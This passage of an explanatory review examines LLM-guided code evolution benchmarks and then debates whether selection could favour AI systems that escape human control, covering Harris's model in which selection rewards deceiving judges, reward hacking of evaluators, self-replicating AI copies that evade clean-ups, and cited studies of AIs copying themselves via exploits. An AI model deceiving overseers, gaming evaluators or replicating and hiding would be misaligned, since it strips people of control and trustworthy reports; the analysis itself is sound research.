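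They chose computer systems because a candidate algorithm is easy to check by running it on typical workloads and measuring the result. By their count, the main contribution of more than a third of papers at five leading conferences in the field is an algorithm designed to improve performance. The 31 doctoral students they surveyed reported spending 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, so a machine that took over both tasks completely would leave more than half of the work to people.

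## The view that people still supply what matters most

The costs that Cheng and colleagues reported for their eleven tasks left out the hours or days people spent preparing each one. Some researchers think this preparation explains more of the results than the search does. People supply the instructions, starting program and evaluator, which largely determine the search space. If these make good solutions easy to find, a much cruder search might find them too.

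Researchers had the same argument earlier about the automatic design of neural networks. In Google's 2018 experiment, evolution beat random search, but in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported that random search could rival leading methods. This was probably because people had already narrowed the search spaces to sensible designs, so even a random choice was often good. Google's researchers, for example, had fixed the overall structure of every network.

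The case for human input needs its own evidence, such as a finding that changing the problem or the prompt affects the results more than changing the search method. Evidence that selection adds little is not enough, because the language model, rather than people, could account for the rest.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and one of the system's developers helped with the runs, so the comparison was not hostile to the system.

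The simpler baseline is independent sampling. It sends the language model the same prompt 2,000 times, runs all the programs that come back, and keeps the best. The other baseline, sequential sampling, lets later programs build on earlier ones:

1. Ask the language model for 20 programs and run them.
2. Pick three at random from those that ran without crashing, and add them and their scores to the prompt.
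3. Ask for 20 more programs with the new prompt, and repeat until there are ten generations.
4. Start again from scratch, six times in all, and keep the best of the 1,200 programs.

A program with a poor score is as likely to enter the next prompt as the best one. But the prompt also includes the scores, so the language model may draw more on the better programs, and the method probably still applies some weak selection.

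Gideoni and colleagues tried all three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, using Gemini 2.5 models, the same bare prompts and a budget of $20 per problem for each method. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on that budget. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems.

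The table shows four of the problems. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better is | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
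| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The baseline's result on six of the nine problems is less impressive than it sounds. On three of those six, including the kissing number, both sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve fell short of the best result known before AlphaEvolve. The simple method only came closer to that result than the complicated one did.

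The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, so building on earlier programs seems to help there. Both baselines needed an extra step in those competitions to repair crashed programs.

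### Changing the problem or the prompt

The uncertainty inequality concerns a curve $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes the curve as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. Mathematicians want the largest constant $C$ for which

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

is true of every curve that meets certain conditions. Any one such curve gives an upper limit on $C$. The search uses curves that are their own Fourier transform, so the limit is simply $A(f)^2$. They have the form

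$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n\, H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right) e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where each $H_{4n}$ is a fixed polynomial and the search chooses the numbers $\alpha_n$.

Earlier mathematicians had stopped at $N = 3$, which gives four terms, and found a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines kept the four terms and lowered the limit to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials, because the originals caused numerical errors at higher orders. On the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The point where the curve stops being negative moved from about 0.5934 to 0.5901.

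On these rounded figures, search alone improved the limit by 0.0002, and the human reformulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. The new limit still needed a search to choose the eight numbers, but any of the three searches would work.

However, this is only one problem. For three others, Gideoni and colleagues tested only the reverse. They made the search space smaller, for instance by banning circles with a radius above 0.1, and all the methods got worse by about the same amount. A search obviously can't find what lies outside its space, so these tests add little support to the claim that reformulating beats searching.

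The prompt can matter too. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result, a recommendation to use circles of different sizes, advice about corners and edges, and the name of a software library for the fine adjustments. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that contained hardly any such advice. But six runs are very few. Even if the prompt made no difference, there would be a one in five chance that the four successes included all three runs with the default prompt.

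The same hints made the baselines slightly worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers watched it make mistakes and wrote the hints to prevent them. If so, the people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit for the small number of attempts ShinkaEvolve is known for.

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

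Code evolution can also design scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question by calling a language model several times. Gideoni and colleagues used three automated methods to design scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. The methods selected scaffolds using the 2024 questions, each asked three times, and the researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated method, compared with about 5% for a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The hand-written scaffold also beat all the others on the 2025 questions.

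Luck accounts for much of the larger fall. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 scaffolds would each get 40% of questions right in the long run, and that each is tested on 90 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so the best of the 50 will usually score above 50%. The search picks that one, which then scores about 40% on new questions.

When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds ten times, they found no clear difference in performance between ShinkaEvolve's and the one found by independent sampling. The chance that ShinkaEvolve's would do better in a single test was 0.49. The researchers got better results when they improved the evaluator by retesting the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing among them, and by comparing their full range of results instead of their averages. Independent sampling then produced a scaffold about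 as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which a person can write in a few lines.

### Inside the search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how code-evolution systems spend their search time, which final scores don't show. It draws on recordings of 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs used five language models and covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The dataset is called EvoTrace, and the software for rerunning parts of it is called EvoReplay.

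In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the language model added had already appeared in an ancestor of the program and been deleted. This share grew over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the language model changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line within five iterations, deleted it again and later restored it again.

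Some of this is harmless, since undoing a bad change also restores old lines. The exact figure is also uncertain, because the main text says the restored lines were identical to the deleted ones, but an appendix says the 30% also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in a number.

The line of descent from the first program to the final winner was short, with a median of six edits in mathematics and four in programming. Evolution's advantage over sampling is supposed to come from accumulating improvements, but here that often meant only a few steps. The large number of dead ends is expected, since every selection process discards most of what it tries.

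Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, so Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether an ordinary tuning method could do that part of the work. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, asked a language model which constants were worth tuning, and tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new setting. With only 24 tests per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. It also matched or beat the whole run's final result for 13 of the 15 programs they compared. In one case, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

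So the later rounds of evolution often did what another method could have done with less computation. That doesn't make the human contribution any larger, because a language model chose which constants to tune, a standard program tuned them, and evolution had already produced the programs that contained them.

The programming tasks came from past contests that score each program on two different sets of test cases, one public and one private. The search used only the public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests and found that the private score improved in nine, got worse in nine and did not change in twelve. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

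### A genetic algorithm against a language model

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the language model contributes to code evolution in a project on quantum error-correcting codes.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are prone to errors, so a code spreads the information in $k$ qubits over a larger number, $n$. Its distance, $d$, is the smallest number of faulty qubits that can corrupt the information undetectably. A code can correct errors in up to $(d-1)/2$ qubits, rounded down, which is five for a distance of 12 and zero for a distance of 2.

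In the main experiment, language models edited Python programs that generate codes for grids of various sizes. For comparison, the researchers ran a classical genetic algorithm that made random changes to the same kind of program. For each search, they added up the largest $k$ found on each of eight grids. The genetic algorithm reached 1,037 on average with 14,000 evaluations, and the language model reached 704 with about 213,000.

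The genetic algorithm did much better by this measure, but its codes had distances of at most 2 and could not correct even one error. The language model's programs also produced codes of distance 12, one of which encodes 16 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits. Researchers often rate these codes by $kd^2/n$, which is 8 for that code. The genetic algorithm's most extreme codes, with $k = n/2$ and $d = 2$, score only 2.

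The test is weaker evidence about language models than it appears, because the genetic algorithm had fewer attempts and no information about distance, and it did exactly what its evaluator rewarded. The language model received estimates of distance, but they were sometimes 12 times too high, and its search also settled on codes of distance 2 at first. Cruz-Benito and colleagues found the error by calculating distance exactly, and they built that method into the later runs. The search could not have detected the error from its own scores, so people clearly supplied something it lacked in this project.

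### Sampling on the same budget

Researchers usually let evolution and independent sampling generate the same number of programs. But the model has to read more text at each step of evolution, because the prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

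A team at IBM Research analysed 600 runs of three code-evolution systems on five tasks. Producing one program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens. The imbalance was far greater in Digital Red Queen, where sampling had only eight attempts.

With equal token budgets, evolution's lead over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where the two were statistically level. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern, with sequential sampling beating independent sampling by about 9% on that problem. Improving earlier programs evidently helps on some problems, even if the search selects those programs crudely.

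Besides the correction for cost, Oved and colleagues also corrected the largest lead, which had been on a task of scheduling database transactions. One system had scored about five times as high as sampling, but the evaluator had accepted a winning program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When they counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the lead shrank to 2%.

### Replies

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive. *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier paper by the IBM team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to distrust single runs. On a task of planning data transfers between clouds, a system called EvoX ranked last of three systems in an average single run, but first when the researchers took the best of forty runs. For circle packing, its expected score rose from 2.6141 with one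 run to 2.6360 with forty. ShinkaEvolve might therefore have won more of the nine problems with more runs. Papers that promote code evolution usually report one to three runs, so the same doubt applies to them.

Defenders of evolution can also argue that a $20 budget is too small. Gideoni and colleagues answer that ShinkaEvolve's developers spent about $12 on circle packing. They also cite later work with budgets of hundreds of dollars, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. But the IBM team's token comparison supports the defenders. It covered only about a fifth of the evolution runs, because the team had no more independent samples. By then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so the team regards its margins as lower bounds.

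The low-budget methods have not matched AlphaEvolve's 593 on the kissing problem. Their best result, 438, was 154 short of the old record. Nobody can attribute the whole gap to selection, because AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, and DeepMind's researchers had decided to evolve programs that improve an existing arrangement. DeepMind's control runs are better evidence for selection. No attempt in these runs could build on an earlier success, and they did worse on two mathematical problems.

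Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that the two baselines don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. That is fair, but they also claim that the baselines never match AlphaEvolve, which contradicts the published table, where sequential sampling matches it on four problems. Their own method repeatedly samples edits to the best program so far, which is selection with a population of one. They report that it outperforms both repeated sampling and evolution. If the result holds up, evolutionary systems need to keep the best program but could drop much of the machinery around it.

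Finally, machines may learn to reformulate problems too. DiscoRL already learns what its agents should predict, which people used to decide. On a smaller scale, a language model in the quantum-code project rewrote the program to concentrate on codes that keep their two variables separate, because the code with the largest $k$ did. On one grid, there are only 5,005 such codes among about 900 billion candidates. The change raised the program's score by 40%, but Cruz-Benito and colleagues later found that every code of this kind in their catalogue had a distance of 2 or 4, which made these codes nearly useless.

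The human reformulation of the uncertainty inequality avoided that problem because a published proof covers sums with any number of terms, so a curve with eight terms still gives a valid limit. A system that rewrites its own search space would need a similar way to check whether it is still solving the original problem.

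## Whether selection would favour algorithms that escape human control

In the systems described so far, machines did much of the design work, but people still set the criteria for choosing which candidates went on to the next round. Some researchers expect people to lose that power because they think competition between companies and between states will select AI systems for traits that make them hard to control, even if nobody wants such systems. Others reply that selection can also produce obedience, as it mostly has over thousands of years of dog breeding.

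### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could favour algorithms that escape human control. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

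AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers reuse old architectures, data and training environments, so new systems resemble old ones even when training starts from scratch. And some systems spread faster because customers prefer them and rivals imitate them. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft later built its own browser on the same technology as Chrome.

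Hendrycks's second premise is that competition does the selecting. A company that hands a task to an AI system will check the work carefully at first. After months without needing to correct anything, it drops the checks to save money, and a rival that keeps them falls behind. Competition also weakens the rules that companies give their systems. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to do better in general, so companies that use them will grow and others will copy them.

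The third premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Even a perfectly obedient product could be selfish in this sense, which makes the premise easier to accept but also means that selfishness alone doesn't imply resistance to control.

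Hendrycks concludes that people could lose control without deciding to give it up. Each company removes a few checks, and the systems become part of power grids and financial markets, where switching them off is disruptive. Later, AI systems develop their own successors, so people have less influence over the next generation. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete it. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent it, and he also proposes constraints on what AI agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

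The first premise is close to an observation about the AI industry. The second is a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, and the third relies heavily on examples of animals that evolved without human breeding.

### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the third premise. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Selection under the same conditions produced the opposite of selfishness because people controlled reproduction.

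According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but he relies on what blind selection does in the wild to predict that AI will be selfish. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between breeding and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that, but say the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

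By their test, today's AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5 and release it; GPT-4 did not produce it by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and regains control of its reproduction, and an AI system would go feral if it started copying itself without supervision.

They concede quite a lot to Hendrycks:

- If AI systems competed and reproduced unsupervised for many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off.
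- Someone could release such systems by accident, or set up a contest of this kind deliberately.
- Domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.
- AI may be harder to regulate than earlier technologies, because it has so many uses and its developers understand its workings so poorly.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That may be true, but people would still have lost control. Their reply is about whether evolution would make AI selfish, and they set aside the separate argument that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power.

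### A laboratory's code-evolution run

In a code-evolution run, an evaluator, usually written by a person, decides which programs persist and favours those with high scores. Selection would therefore favour escape from human control only if escaping raised a program's score. A scheduling rule evolved by AlphaEvolve, for example, gains nothing from resisting deletion, because the system does the copying.

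The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think newer systems are moving away from this arrangement. In an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" (AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution), they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from the environment. One of their examples of movement towards the ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on two programming benchmarks that people chose, which would still make the system a case of breeding.

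But breeders can only select on what they observe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potato varieties bred by people have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour in tests, and a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

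A mathematical model shows how selection controlled by people could still reward deception. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing each one's successors get. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of system $m$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

Here $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that system $m$ designs system $n$, and $f_m$ is the fitness of system $m$. People can't control $Q_{nm}$, but they assign $f_m$ by allocating computing resources.

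Biologists can often treat mutations as small and roughly reversible, but Harris's systems may differ completely from their parents and never return to an earlier design. Fitness then need not rise, because a good system might design bad successors. Harris proves that it does approach the highest value the process can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Roughly, this means that the system starts a line of descendants just like itself.

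Suppose people judge the systems, and a system's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at misleading the judges. A system that scores 8 for ability and 0 for deception loses to one that scores 7 for ability and 2 for deception. Over many generations, selection therefore favours both traits, and people breed for deception without wanting to, even though they control reproduction completely, as a dog breeder does.

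This also weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that a system which hides its motives to survive must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. In Harris's model, the system needs no motive as long as it makes people overrate it, for whatever reason, and passes that tendency on.

Harris suggests allocating computing by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment. The mathematical problems given to AlphaEvolve come close to this. Algorithms could then exploit flaws in the automatic test, which is known as reward hacking, instead of fooling people. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any ability they have to adapt to what people do. It proves that deception would spread if it added to fitness, but not how much deception adds to fitness in a real laboratory.

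Researchers who favour evolving AI have raised a different concern, about open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards a fixed goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman ask whether people can control the creativity of such a search without losing what makes it useful. Rewarding novelty worked well for the robots in the maze, but it gives people less control over what the search produces. They may still control reproduction, as breeders do, without knowing what kind of algorithm will result.

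### A market for AI products

Customers, developers and regulators all help select which AI products succeed. This selection favours useful and low-priced products, and safe ones if buyers can recognise safety or the law requires it. As Hendrycks points out, it can also favour products that only seem useful. Boudry says that the pressure so far has been towards obedient and helpful systems, which are sometimes annoyingly cautious and flattering. Flattery is hardly a sign of a desire to dominate, but it suggests that a market can select for pleasing people over serving them well.

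Boudry and Friederich draw their main evidence about markets from other technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed, partly because an accident could ruin a company. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

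These examples refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Air passengers want safe planes because they fly on them, and crashes make the news. An AI product might harm people who never bought it, or mislead its users without their noticing.

Boudry quotes two objections by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to the comparison with domestication. The first is that nobody centrally controls open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer may select for docility, and a platform that uses the model may then select for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, as with medieval crops and dogs. He thinks the breeders' varied aims make AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type, though he accepts that some breeders will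 have bad intentions and cause social harm.

The second objection is that farmers selected for traits such as milk yield and crop size, which don't help an animal or plant escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system escape. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But *The Selfish Machine?* itself says that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. Developers have strong incentives to build systems that have such a conception, and chess programs are weak evidence that those systems would be as easy to control.

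Much of the disagreement about markets comes down to two quantities, which appear separately in the Price equation. This is the standard formula for how the average value $\bar z$ of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks appeals to it, and Harris derives it as

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

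The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait have higher fitness $f$ relative to the average $\bar f$. The second measures how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait, weighted by each type's share after selection, $x_n^{\text{sel}}$.

In a hypothetical market, half of all AI products mislead their users, and each misleading product has 1.2 times as many successors as an honest one. Selection alone would raise the misleading share from 50% to 54.5% in one round. If developers also retrain the successors and make one in ten of the misleading ones honest, the share falls to 49.1%, and over many rounds it settles at 40%. Developers eliminate the trait only if they correct more than one in six, because $1.2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 1$. This threshold assumes that no honest product ever turns into a misleading one.

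Hendrycks emphasises the advantage of misleading people, while Boudry emphasises the rate of correction. Boudry says laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, and he cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to improve alignment. He also attributes much apparent deception to language models' tendency to continue whatever story they are given. Rising scores on alignment tests are some evidence that correction works, but scores would also rise if models just got better at passing the tests. Neither side offers figures for both the advantage of misleading people and the rate of correction.

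### Programs that copy themselves

If programs copy themselves without supervision, which variants persist depends on how many lasting copies they make, rather than on anyone's choice. Selection then favours variants that find computers to run on, take memory and processing time from others, and avoid deletion. Boudry and Müller's team agree that this kind of evolution would be dangerous.

Researchers have observed such selection on a small scale. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital world in which simple programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no fitness score set by a person. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, drawing on the April paper, reports that parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. The hosts evolved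 resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheats invaded them.

Tierra shows that blind selection can produce selfish programs without any biology. But its programs were tiny, lived in a closed world, and only had to copy themselves. We can't infer from the experiment how easily a large AI system could survive on other people's computers, where it would need far more resources and somebody may be looking for it.

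*Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, cites one study in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and another in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it could allow evolution to begin, since copying becomes Darwinian once copies differ in ways they pass on and some spread faster than others. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper had said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that current systems still depended on people for maintenance.

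Their main warning about such systems is an analogy with antibiotic resistance. The bacteria that survive a drug are often those it works badly on, and their descendants make up the next population. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI system have escaped and ten of them are hard to detect. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About ten ordinary copies and five hidden ones survive, so the hidden share rises from 1% to a third. If the survivors multiply at equal rates and a second clean-up works in the same way, the hidden share rises to 96%. The same arithmetic applies to anything that inherits the ability to hide, but nobody has reported AI systems evolving like this outside a laboratory.

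Other parts of the case are also analogies. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the April paper, mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The comparison supports the claim that AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence, but it doesn't show that any AI system is close to becoming dangerous through evolution. AI might also evolve much faster than a virus, because developers can merge useful features from different models and a language model can search for the code it needs rather than depend on a chance mutation. Boudry and Friederich argue that this sharing between lineages makes AI evolution less Darwinian, but it could still be faster.

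Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though he concedes in a footnote that early humans wiped out several species of large animals. He answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI. This argument depends on the defending systems being both capable and reliably under control, which is the point in dispute.

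Despite this disagreement, Boudry and Müller's team recommend similar precautions. Boudry thinks self-replicating agents should probably be illegal. The abstract of the April paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to the paper, argues that regulators can't apply such controls until they can measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further and says central human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". It is hard to see how anyone could achieve that for models whose weights are already public.

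## Whether evolved winners hold up outside the contest they won

An evolved algorithm can replace a human design, or escape human control, only if it works outside the test that selected it. The evidence so far is mixed. The specialists in *Digital Red Queen* were brittle, and some evolved programs got worse on private tests as they improved on public ones. A Google DeepMind study of game-solving algorithms provides more detail because the researchers examined the components of their winning algorithms.

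### Regret and exploitability

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that solve games with hidden information, such as poker. The first family of algorithms minimises regret. A player's regret for an action is how much better that action would have done than what the player actually did.

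Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player adds up each action's regrets and picks actions in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals as zero. In the next round, the player picks paper with a chance of 1/3 and scissors with a chance of 2/3. If the player picks scissors and loses to rock, rock's regret grows by 1 and paper's by 2. The totals are then 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the chances become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

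Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, minimises regret at every possible decision in a game while all the players learn against each other. Their strategies may never settle from one round to the next, so the algorithm returns a weighted average of the strategies from all rounds.

The researchers scored each algorithm by the exploitability of the strategies it produced, which is how much the players could gain on average by switching to the best possible reply:

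$$\text{Exploitability}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_{\sigma'_i} u_i(\sigma'_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the set of strategies of all $N$ players, $\sigma_{-i}$ is that set without player $i$'s strategy, and $u_i$ is what player $i$ wins on average. If both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, either could switch to always choosing paper and win half the games while losing a quarter. That is a gain of 0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both choose each action a third of the time, neither can gain by switching, so the exploitability is zero.

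This evaluator is demanding because it always scores a strategy against its worst-case opponent, so a strategy can't score well by suiting one particular opponent. But an algorithm can still suit the particular games people test it on.

### VAD-CFR and its simpler version

AlphaEvolve started from CFR+, a human-designed variant. It could rewrite how regrets add up, how they turn into a strategy, and how strategies enter the average. It scored each candidate on exploitability after 1,000 iterations, averaged over four games: two small forms of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The winner was Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR).

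People had already found that shrinking old regrets at a fixed rate helps. VAD-CFR varies the rate with how much the regrets fluctuate. At iteration $t$, it multiplies a positive total by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and a negative one by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$. When the regrets are close to zero, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = -0.1$, so at iteration 100 it keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one. At the highest level of fluctuation, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -0.6$, and it keeps 99% and 6%. An action that did badly early on therefore soon gets another chance. VAD-CFR also increases new positive regrets by 10% and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.

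VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games. Four of the 18 were used for selection, so it won at least 11 of the 14 others. That is good, but most of the 14 closely resemble the games used for selection, such as Goofspiel with five cards or Liar's Dice with six-sided dice. Only three, Colonel Blotto and two versions of Battleship, belong to families not used for selection.

Li and colleagues then stripped VAD-CFR down to a short program called WOP-CFR, which has fixed discount rates and a simple weighting by time. They compared the two with a logarithmic score. For each game, take the exploitability of VAD-CFR, divide it by that of WOP-CFR, and take the base-10 logarithm, so that a positive score means the simpler program did better. The typical score was +0.119 on the held-out games and −0.802 on the training games. Undoing the logarithms gives

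$$10^{0.119} \approx 1.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{0.802} \approx 6.3$$

WOP-CFR typically did about 1.3 times better than VAD-CFR on games that had played no part in the selection, and about six times worse on the four that had. This pattern suggests that VAD-CFR's extra machinery overfitted those four games. Some of that machinery is odd in any case, because when VAD-CFR averages strategies, one factor raises the weight of iterations with large regrets and another lowers it.

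The factor of six is less reliable than the other factor. The typical score is an interquartile mean, like DiscoRL's Atari score, and with four training games it averages only the middle two. If the researchers looked at the held-out scores while deciding what to remove, they partly selected WOP-CFR using the held-out games, which are then no longer a clean test of it.

The delay of 500 iterations is suspicious because it is exactly half of the 1,000 after which the evaluator scored each candidate. Li and colleagues point out in a footnote that the language model produced the number without being given the length of the test, and the prompt they print doesn't mention it. But selection could still have fitted the delay to the test. If the model proposes delays of 50, 500 and 900, selection keeps whichever scores best at iteration 1,000. Leaving out early iterations is sensible, since the strategies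 are still poor, but the best delay may depend on when you stop. Someone who stops VAD-CFR at iteration 400 has no average strategy, and WOP-CFR has the same delay. Runs of 200 and 10,000 iterations would show whether 500 is a good choice in general.

### Evolved rules for choosing opponents

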